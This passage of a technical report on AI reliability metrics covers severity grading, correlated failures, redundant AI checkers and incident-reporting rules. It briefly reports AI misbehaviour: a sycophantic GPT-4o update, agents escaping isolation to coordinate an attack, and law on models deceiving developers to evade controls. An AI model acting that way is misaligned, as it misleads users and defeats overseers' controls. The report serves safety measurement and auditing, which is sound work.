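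That 0.84 isn't directly comparable with Penda's 0.22 to 0.29 because it is a Gwet's coefficient, which corrects for chance differently. Suppose two physicians grade 1,000 failures. Both call 20 of them severe, each calls another 30 severe that the other doesn't, and they agree that 920 aren't severe. They agree on 94% of failures, but kappa is 0.37 and Gwet's coefficient is 0.93. When one physician calls a failure severe, the other agrees only 40% of the time. That 40% is the most useful of these numbers for anyone who needs a count of severe failures, but readers can calculate it only if the operator publishes the full table of grades.

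Wu and colleagues report that their physicians' ratings agreed 95.5% of the time, but ratings could count as agreement even when the physicians disagreed about severity. Three physicians rated each possible action on a nine-point scale, and ratings within a three-point range counted as agreement. For an action the AI should have recommended, a 7 meant that leaving it out would do mild harm, an 8 moderate harm and a 9 severe harm, so ratings of 7, 8 and 9 for the same action counted as agreement.

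To limit the effect of such disagreement, Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians called it severe. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* used the more severe grade when two clinicians disagreed. If each clinician has a 70% chance of calling a borderline error severe, it counts as severe 34% of the time under the first rule and 91% under the second. An operator can show how much the choice of rule matters by publishing the severe count under both.

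Replacing the physicians with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different language models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.042, where 1 is perfect), although each model was consistent with itself. In Wu and colleagues' study, physicians had already set the severity of each action, so the AI grader only had to match a model's advice to their list. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. An operator can do the same with a written list of errors and their severity classes, which also prevents anyone from softening a grade after seeing the results.

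The FAA accepts that classifying failures by severity is "necessarily qualitative" and still bases its limits on that classification. Counting failures without grading them also involves a judgment, because it gives a wrong citation the same weight as a fatal dose.

### Near misses

A *near miss* is a failure that could have done harm but didn't, because someone caught it or because of luck. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, notes that medical safety bodies commonly include near misses among the events staff should report. Near misses are more common than injuries, so an operator can learn from them before anyone is hurt.

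The number of near misses is a poor measure of safety on its own. Suppose pharmacists catch 900 dangerous answers one year and miss 100, then catch 950 the next year and miss 50. Near misses have gone up, but half as many dangerous answers reach patients. The assistant gave 1,000 dangerous answers in both years, so it has not improved. An operator needs to report both caught and uncaught failures to show which part of the system has changed.

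Voluntary reports also miss most errors. Penda's staff can report harm, potential harm and near misses, but they filed only 12 reports during the study, or about one in 3,300 visits. The physicians who graded records found treatment errors in roughly half of them. Many of those errors were probably minor, but the reports are still far too few to serve as a count of errors.

The reports were still useful for identifying causes. None described harm caused by the AI's advice. In three cases from the group without the tool, AI Consult had raised red alerts in the background that might have prevented the problem, including one before the death of a young adult with chest pain. In three cases from the group with the tool, clinicians either hadn't seen the alerts or hadn't acted on them. One of these patients, an infant with low oxygen, died early in the study, when red alerts weren't reliably visible.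 The model's error rate wouldn't have reflected that fault, because the model had raised the right alerts.

A near-miss record should therefore state what prevented the harm. If a pharmacist spotted a tenfold overdose during a routine check, the same check may well catch the next one. But if the patient avoided harm only because they happened to have run out of the medicine, nothing will stop the next one, so the operator should treat the failure as urgently as if it had caused an injury.

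## Stating how many failures can happen together

A severity grade describes a single failure, so it doesn't show whether a thousand moderate failures will be spread over a year or all happen in one afternoon. Failures can happen together for at least four reasons, and each calls for different precautions.

| What the failures share | Example for the pharmacy assistant | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
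| The same input, reaching many copies of one model | A news story prompts thousands of people to ask the same question, and every copy gets it wrong | Testing common questions and correcting answers quickly |
| A faulty update | A new version misreads a table of doses | Releasing updates in stages and keeping the old version ready |
| An outside event | A network outage cuts off the drug database | A plan for working without the database |
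| A weakness that different models have in common | The assistant and the AI that checks it both learned the same outdated advice | Measuring how often the two fail on the same question |

### How correlation changes the count

Let *r* be the correlation between the results of any two demands on the same day. Correlation leaves the expected number of failures, *Np*, unchanged, but the variance of the number of failures is

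*Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

The part in square brackets is the design effect from the discussion of repeated tests, treating a whole day's traffic as one group. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far a day's count typically is from the average. The table uses 2,000,000 demands a day and a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, so the expected count is always 100.

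| Correlation *r* | Design effect | Standard deviation of the daily count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 3 | 17 |
| 0.00001 | 21 | 46 |
| 0.0001 | 201 | 142 |
| 0.001 | 2,001 | 447 |

A correlation of 0.00001 has almost no effect on any one pair of answers. If one is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong rises from 5 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000. The correlation still matters because two million answers form about two trillion pairs.

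Tests before release would not reveal a correlation this small, because it would raise the variance by only 2% in a sample of 2,000 answers. An operator with steady traffic can estimate *r* from live records by dividing the variance of the daily failure counts by their mean, subtracting 1, and dividing the result by *N*. If the daily counts have a mean of 100 and a variance of 2,100, the estimate of *r* is (21 − 1) / 2,000,000, or 0.00001.

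Growth in traffic doesn't reduce the relative variation in correlated failures much, as it does for independent ones. If traffic rises tenfold, the expected count becomes 1,000 a day. With independent failures, the standard deviation is then 32, or 3% of the mean, down from 10%. With *r* still at 0.00001, the standard deviation is about 450, or 45% of the mean, almost the same share as before.

The standard deviation can still fail to show how bad the worst day is. System B, the pharmacy assistant with the faulty update, has a correlation of about 0.0045 and a standard deviation of about 950 failures a day. But it has about 50 failures a day on 364 days of the year and 18,250 on the other, which is 19 standard deviations above the mean. An operator who examined 30 consecutive days would have about a 92% chance of missing the bad day and, if they missed it, would find no sign of correlation.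 A report should therefore give the size of the largest event as well as a measure of spread.

### Copies that make the same mistake

On 18 May 2026, seven of Waymo's driverless taxis drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. A month earlier, five had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on a single day. Waymo described both episodes in a recall notice to the US road-safety agency, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo attributed the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall covered all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver.

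Seven human drivers would be very unlikely to make this mistake independently in one region on one day, but seven copies of the same software can all make it if they meet similar road layouts. Treating the seven cars as independent failures gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 14 for the expected number of failures over a similar period. Treating them as one cluster gives an upper limit of 5.6 clusters, or 39 cars if every cluster has seven.

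Copies can also influence each other. In August 2026, the evaluator METR published an account of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation but found a way to exchange messages. Many of them joined an attack on an outside company. The formula for variance can describe the resulting clustering of failures, but *r* measured on agents working alone would not have predicted it. A developer who relies on isolation to keep failures separate therefore needs to test that isolation. A report of such an event should give both the number of agents involved and the number of separate incidents, so that readers can see its scale and that the agents cooperated.

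### Updates that reach everyone

Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses in the autumn of 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a long-standing feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The problem began when a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then wrongly determine that it was in the way and drive on while children might still be crossing.

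| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | The new release reached most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known failure |
| October | Engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee approved an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 affected cars |

The fault lasted up to 56 days after the first known failure. Waymo took 38 of those days to notice the pattern, find the cause and approve the fix, but only 12 to install the fix across the fleet. Faster detection would have helped more than faster installation. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions.

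The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents of Waymo cars passing school buses in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. By late January the district had documented 23 incidents in total, Education Week (2026) reported. In November 2026, federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says most of the violations came after the fix.

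At least one of the later incidents involved a different fault. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. It sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. A count of "school buses passed" includes both this case and the autumn ones, but fixing the car's predictions could not have corrected the worker's answer. An operator who groups failures only by outcome may therefore conclude that a fix failed when a second cause was responsible, or miss the second cause because the first seems to explain every case.

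A chatbot update can spread faster than this. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and on 28 April began a reversal that took about a day. The company's standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had given good results, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Most of the flattering replies would have seemed minor if graded one at a time. They were a problem because a very large number of people got them in the same few days, including some who might have acted on bad advice because ChatGPT had endorsed it.

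### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a power substation cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and left some cars waiting in traffic.

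Waymo (2026) gave California regulators a fuller account. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they couldn't proceed without outside help. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of those stops. Waymo noted that the total includes stops for ordinary reasons, such as congestion, so the blackout caused fewer than 1,593.

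San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. This is nearly twice the number of cars Waymo had in the area, so the figure probably counts stops instead of vehicles. The sources are consistent on recoveries, since the authority's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is just under 4% of 1,593. The authority also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the blackout.

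Asking for help is a sensible precaution for a single car, but all of the cars depended on the same remote staff. In an invented example, 800 cars each ask for help once every four hours, and each request takes a minute. Three or four people can handle that, so a team of 20 has plenty of spare capacity. If a blackout makes every car ask for help after every 15 minutes of driving, answering promptly would take more than 50 people. The team of 20 can answer only 1,200 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer every 40 minutes and spends about 24 of those minutes waiting.

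Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as cars started having trouble. Waymo says requests began rising well above normal at about 5 pm and that it suspended service at about 5:55 pm. The blackout also made recovery harder. Waymo's own depots lost power, and Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others.

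Crash rates don't cover events in which many cars need help at once, so the city also needed a forecast of how many cars that could be, how many the staff could handle, and what would happen to the rest. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help with dark traffic signals, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power.

### Whether a second system helps

Many operators add a second AI system to check the first. If each system fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand only once in a million. The *beta factor*, written *β*, measures how far this is from the truth. It is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause, and the IEC 61508 safety standard includes a method based on it. If *q* is the failure probability of each of two similar systems,

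chance that both fail ≈ *βq* + [(1 − *β*)*q*]²

The first term is the chance of a common cause that defeats both systems. The second is the chance that two unrelated failures coincide.

| Beta factor | How often both systems fail, if each fails once in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,100 |

Even a beta factor of 1% removes most of the expected benefit. A third system hardly helps, because the common cause makes it fail too. With a beta factor of 10%, adding a third system lowers the chance that all of them fail from 1 in 9,900 to 1 in 10,000. Having a second model read the first one's answers therefore doesn't by itself satisfy a safety rule like aviation's, under which no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

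#### Copies of the same model

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured joint failures in 18,000 simulated tasks. In each task, one agent did some work and handed the result to a second. The researchers kept the first agent's model the same and varied the second's. Fixed rules determined whether each agent had failed, so the results don't include errors from an AI judge.

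| Second agent | Both failed | Expected if independent | Both failed, as a share of missions with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
| Different model, same vendor | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
| Different model and vendor | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% |

Two copies of one model both failed on 2,177 of the 2,418 missions where at least one failed. When the first copy failed, the second succeeded only 8% of the time. Using a different vendor's model as the second agent raised that rate to only 13%.

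The models differed in quality as well as vendor, so the worse result for different vendors in the last column may not be due to the change of vendor. The same-vendor substitute was weaker and failed on 51% of missions, often alone, which lowers the share of failures in common. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore compared *odds ratios*, which are less sensitive to how often each agent fails. An odds ratio divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The ratio is 1 if the agents fail independently. It was about 780 for two copies of the same model, 130 for two models from one vendor and 110 for models from different vendors. The fall from 780 is clear, but the difference between 130 and 110 could be due to chance.

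Some of the joint failures may have come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second one's job harder. But the handoff can't explain all of them. In a separate arrangement, two copies of one model worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output, and both failed on 83% to 85% of the missions on which either failed. A more important limit is that the agents failed on more than a third of missions, so these results may not apply to rare failures. Failures that happen once in 10,000 demands may be more random, or concentrated on a few questions that every copy gets wrong.

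#### Different models with the same weaknesses

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines whether different models tend to choose the same wrong answer. In one set of results, from 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. In a second set, from 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

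Random choice is too low a baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models' errors on each question to estimate how tempting its wrong answers were. Across 38 models, they still found more shared errors than this correction predicted. They also measured how similarly two models wrote by testing how much space compressing their responses together saved. Pairs with the least similar writing had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The relationship was weak but was in the same direction on all ten sets of questions. A buyer could use such a measure to shortlist a second model, but would still need to test both models on the actual job.

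Shared errors also make AI grading less accurate. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked an answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. An operator who uses one model to find another's failures can therefore underestimate both the failure rate and the beta factor.

People can also meet the same error at one company after another. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but around 20% got none when each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so the 20% isn't a failure rate, but it shows why a rejected applicant can't count on the next firm's AI to judge differently.

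Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions about world events to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so averaging the three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were uncorrelated. Part of the correlation comes from the measure, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but anyone relying on the forecasts would still find them wrong together.

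#### Majority votes

In the chemical-label test described earlier, Tunctürk and colleagues combined three models by keeping each hazard statement that a majority reported. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 runs in which a single model failed. However, it failed once in 90 runs, while the best model, GPT-5-mini, didn't fail.

| System | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| Best model alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
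| Middle model alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Weakest model alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | 3.6% to 6.2% |

As before, the ranges reflect different priors and leave out sampling error. Voting protected against the weaker models but did not clearly beat the best one, and nine substances are too few to show a difference between the two. The protection is useful to an operator who doesn't know which model is best, or who expects the best one to change.

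The software that combines the answers can also fail, and extra models don't help when it does. If this voter fails with probability *v* and the models' majority is wrong with probability *m*, the whole system fails with probability

*v* + (1 − *v*)*m*

Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a voter with a 5% failure rate would largely erase the vote's advantage over the middle model. The one wrong vote in their test came from a weakness of this kind. A server error removed one model's answer, so the other two had to agree, but one of them had left out a hazard statement.

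Tunctürk and colleagues adapt the beta factor to models of unequal quality by applying it to the best model's failure rate, since models can't share more failures than the best one has. If all of the best model's failures are shared, voting can't do better than that model alone. They had too few failures to estimate the factor, so they tried values from 0 to 1. The choice made little difference to the result because their best model failed so rarely.

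An operator with enough data should measure joint failures directly, because an assumed pattern of correlation can be wrong in a way that more data won't reveal. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three components and fitted a standard model to how often each one succeeded and how often each pair did. The fitted model matched those figures but estimated a 39% chance that all three succeed, when the true chance was 33%. With 250 simulated missions, the model's 95% lower bound was correct in only 36% of trials. With 2,000 missions, it was correct in only 1%, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

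Suppose a model that checks the pharmacy assistant's answers catches 99 of 100 planted errors. Multiplying its 1% miss rate by the assistant's failure rate of 1 in 10,000 suggests that one answer in a million is wrong and gets past the checker. But if the checker misses 80% of the assistant's real errors, the true figure is 1 in 12,500. A redundancy claim should therefore give the checker's miss rate on the assistant's own errors and the number of errors tested. Without this evidence, the cautious assumption is that the pair fails as often as the better system does alone.

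### One fix for every copy

Identical copies also have an advantage, because a developer can install the same fix on all of them. Waymo installed its school bus fix on 3,067 cars in 12 days. If that many human drivers had the same bad habit around school buses, someone would have to retrain each of them, and some would relapse. A fault that causes 10 failures a day for eight weeks and then disappears produces 560 failures. A workforce that makes the same mistake five times a day, and can't be retrained all at once, reaches that total in 16 weeks and keeps making the mistake.

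Grouped failures can also be easier to prevent. Catching the faulty update before release would have prevented half of System B's failures that year. System A's failures have no common cause, so halving them might take hundreds of separate improvements.

A shared fix can leave the same fault in every car if engineers misunderstand the cause. After the seven cars entered closed lanes in May 2026, Waymo updated its freeway-capable cars between 16 and 29 June. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones, Claims Journal reported. Waymo then halted freeway driving nationally and announced a second recall for closed lanes, though it was still developing the remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events. The recalls announced that month covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo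 Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

A fix is also an update, so it too can cause failures in every copy. The school-bus fault came from a change to how the cars predicted other vehicles' behaviour. Engineers take that risk again if they rush a repair to every copy, but releasing it in stages leaves some copies with the old fault for longer.

Restricting a system is often quicker than repairing it. Waymo limited freeway driving the day after the May incidents, but took about six weeks to finish updating the cars. An operator should therefore measure the time to stop a failure separately from the time to fix its cause. Neither stopping a failure nor fixing its cause helps someone who has already suffered permanent harm, so the ability to fix every copy at once is most useful when failures are mild, reversible and easy to detect. It can't make up for a large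 first event when the errors are fatal.

### What to report

System B's operator could report its correlated failures as follows. The details are invented to match the earlier example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Largest single-cause event | About 18,200 wrong answers in one day, after an update misread a table of doses |
| Failures by cause | 18,200 from the update; 18,300 with no known common cause |
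| Shared components | One model, one drug database, one hosting company and one on-call team |
| Speed of rollout | Every update reaches all users within an hour |
| Time to detect and roll back | 22 hours to notice the fault, then 2 hours to restore the old version |

Failures should be grouped into events by their cause rather than by the day they happened. The school-bus fault lasted for weeks without producing an unusually bad day, so a report of the worst day alone would have missed it. Failures with an unknown cause should be listed separately, because an operator that assumes they are independent may hide a common cause that nobody has found. The list of shared components should include people, since remote staff limited Waymo's response in the blackout even though they weren't part of the cars' software.

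The speed of a rollout determines how many people a faulty update can reach before anyone notices. If System B's developer had sent the update to 1% of traffic for the first day, it would have caused about 180 wrong answers instead of 18,200. The fault produced one wrong answer in about 110, so a pharmacist who checked 500 answers from the new version would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. The check would have taken just over eight hours.

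Staged release is less likely to catch faults with rare triggers. If a fault affects 1 question in 100,000, the first day's 20,000 questions have an 18% chance of including an affected question. Such a fault would probably reach every user, so the operator still needs live monitoring and a fast way to restore the old version.

The largest event on record may also be much smaller than the largest that could happen. A year without a large event gives no limit on the size of the next one, but an operator can calculate such a limit from its own controls:

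largest possible event = demands per hour × share of traffic reached × hours until the operator stops it

System B answers about 83,000 questions an hour, so a faulty update that reaches everyone and runs for 24 hours could produce up to two million wrong answers. Limiting the update to 1% of traffic on the first day lowers that maximum to 20,000, provided the operator detects the fault before expanding the release. This limit applies only to faults introduced by an update. A blackout or a sudden rush of identical questions can affect the whole service from the first minute, and the maximum then depends on how quickly the operator can restrict or suspend the service.

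## What reporting rules collect and how outsiders can check

Most people who have to judge a reliability claim can't see the operator's logs, so they rely on what the operator must report by law and what an auditor can confirm. For a system used at high volume, they need to know the failures, the exposure, the severity and the common causes. The table shows which of these are collected under each of six reporting regimes.

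| Regime | Failures | Exposure | Severity | Common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation accidents | Deaths, serious injuries, substantial damage and some listed incidents | Flight hours, collected separately | Defined levels of injury and damage | Findings of investigations |
| US aviation voluntary reports | Whatever staff choose to report | No | Described but not verified | Hazards that several reports mention |
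| US order on automated-vehicle crashes | Crashes above set thresholds | No | Worst injury, airbags, towing | Only in separate recall notices |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | No | Type of harm | The provider's investigation |
| EU code of practice, most powerful models | Serious incidents | No | Type of harm | Root-cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | No | Only extreme cases qualify | A short description |

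Only the aviation accident data can be used to calculate a failure rate. The three AI regimes also cover only serious harm, so they would miss almost all of the pharmacy assistant's 73,000 wrong answers a year.

### Aviation accidents and voluntary reports

After an accident, an aircraft's operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately and file a written report within 10 days. The rule is in *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), published in the eCFR, the US government's online text of federal regulations. It defines its terms exactly, which leaves operators little room to argue about what counts. An accident is an event between boarding and disembarking in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. Serious injury includes more than 48 hours in hospital and any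 broken bone except a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose.

Even if nobody was hurt, operators must also give immediate notice of certain events, such as a fire in flight or the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays. An AI operator could have a similar list. For the pharmacy assistant, it might include any hour when the program that blocks dangerous doses wasn't running.

Accident reports don't contain the total hours flown, so for general aviation, which is mostly private flying, the hours come from an FAA survey. AOPA, a pilots' association, puts the total at 28.5 million hours a year. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* gives a rate of 0.721 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours for 2024, which would be about 205 fatal accidents in 28.5 million hours. If the survey overstated the hours by 10%, the true rate would be about 0.79.

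The count and the rate can also cover different events. NTSB's *US Civil Aviation Accident Statistics* (2026) includes sabotage, suicide and other intentional acts in its accident counts but excludes them from its rates. This is reasonable because the NTSB publishes the rule. Since May 2026, its public dashboard has also shown the causes and contributing factors that investigators found (NTSB, 2026), so outsiders can look for recurring causes.

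Voluntary reports go to a separate programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the December 1974 crash of TWA Flight 514, which killed all 92 people on board, as part of the programme's history. A United Airlines incident that October had foreshadowed the crash, but United shared the warning only within the company. The reporting system opened in 1976 and received 106,087 reports in 2023 from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others.

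### The US order on automated-vehicle crashes

The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, collects crash reports from about 100 named companies. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person watches the road. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

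| What happened in the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

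A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

This version took effect on 16 June 2025. It dropped the one-day deadline for some crashes, added the $1,000 threshold and cut duplicate reports. A fall in reported minor crashes after that date may only reflect the new threshold. Companies also no longer file a monthly report when they have no crashes, so a missing report can mean either that a company had none or that it failed to file. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that it no longer required some reports and did little about under-reporting.

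The largest gap is in exposure data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. In April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location and to keep one up-to-date record per crash. For its own study, the institute had excluded 25% of the records because the event wasn't on a public road, the vehicle was under manual control, or there was no crash. It then excluded 78% of the rest as milder than the crashes people report to the police, which left about one in six of the original records.

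NHTSA declined to collect mileage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a means of comparing companies, and says that NHTSA can request mileage in a follow-up investigation. That description is fair, since a single crash can reveal a defect even when mileage is unknown. But NHTSA then has to decide whether to investigate without knowing whether a company's crash rate has risen. Waymo can publish crash rates only because it combines its own mileage data with the mandatory crash reports.

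The order also leaves out failures that don't result in a crash. It did not require Waymo to report cars that passed stopped school buses or stood still in the San Francisco blackout, unless a crash resulted. NHTSA can still investigate such events, and recall law requires companies to report safety defects. The recall notices give the cause and the number of vehicles affected.

### Serious incidents under AI laws

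The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to national authorities. These are incidents in which the system directly or indirectly leads to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73, a provider must generally report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. After reporting, the provider must investigate, without first changing the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. US aviation rules similarly require an operator to preserve the wreckage and records.

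The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list, which covers uses such as hiring and education. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply. The European Commission published draft guidance on the article in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

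Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days, much like those in Article 73, and adds a 5-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. Developers who sign the code also promise an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports should include a root-cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses, which goes beyond the other AI rules.

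Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this duty applied to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face, but may not apply to future incidents. Uuk (2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They have 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

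- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

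The law also defines catastrophic risk to include only particular causes, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction. System B's faulty update produced about 180 serious failures in a day, but the law would almost certainly not cover it because wrong doses from a misread table are not one of those causes. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

### What incident databases can and can't show

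Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news stories, include failures that no law requires anyone to report. The number of entries depends on three things:

reports = exposure × failure rate × share of failures that someone reports

Suppose a database has 73 reports about the pharmacy assistant one year and 146 the next. The failure rate may have doubled, or the number of questions or journalists' interest may have doubled instead. The reports would also double if use tripled while the failure rate fell by a third. To calculate the failure rate from the number of reports, one also needs to know the number of questions and the share of failures that get reported.

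Aviation's voluntary reports show that such counts can change a lot for reasons other than safety. They fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights, so the fall doesn't show that flying became safer. Monthly reports rose from about 400 in the programme's early days to 8,841 in 2023. The FAA warns against using the counts to measure trends because many similar events go unreported and nobody verifies most of the reports.

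The FAA still recommends using the reports to find hazards, and one good description can be enough to reveal one. After an alert about confusing markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. AI developers can likewise use incident reports to add new kinds of failure to their tests. Pan and colleagues recommend pairing the reports with exposure data so that they can also be used to estimate rates.

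An outside database can also reveal gaps in an operator's own records. Suppose the operator has logged 300 serious failures, an outside database lists 20, and 15 of those 20 are in the log. The operator seems to have found about three-quarters of its serious failures, which suggests a total of

300 × 20 / 15 = 400

With 20 outside cases, the 95% interval runs from about 330 to 590. The calculation also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a failure more likely to be on the other. Dramatic failures are likely to be on both, which makes the log look more complete than it is.

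### How an auditor can check a claim

Six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies are to form internal safety teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply. An audit of controls can confirm that a company follows its procedures without confirming any failure rate. To confirm a rate, an auditor needs to make six further checks.

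| Check | What it catches | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare logged exposure with an independent source | A padded or incomplete denominator | Usage totals and invoices or hosting bills |
| Regrade a random sample blind | Lenient grading, or a definition that has shifted | The answers and the written failure definition |
| Plant known failures | Failures that the monitoring misses | A way into the monitoring system that its staff can't see |
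| Recompute the intervals | Clustered failures treated as independent | Counts by day, kind of question and version |
| Ask for the largest common-cause event | A bad day hidden in a yearly average | Incident records and release dates |
| Match the evidence to the version in use | Results from a retired version | Records of the model, instructions and tools |

Suppose an auditor examines the pharmacy operator's claim of 1.0 failures per 10,000 answers, with an interval of 0.8 to 1.2, over 730 million questions a year.

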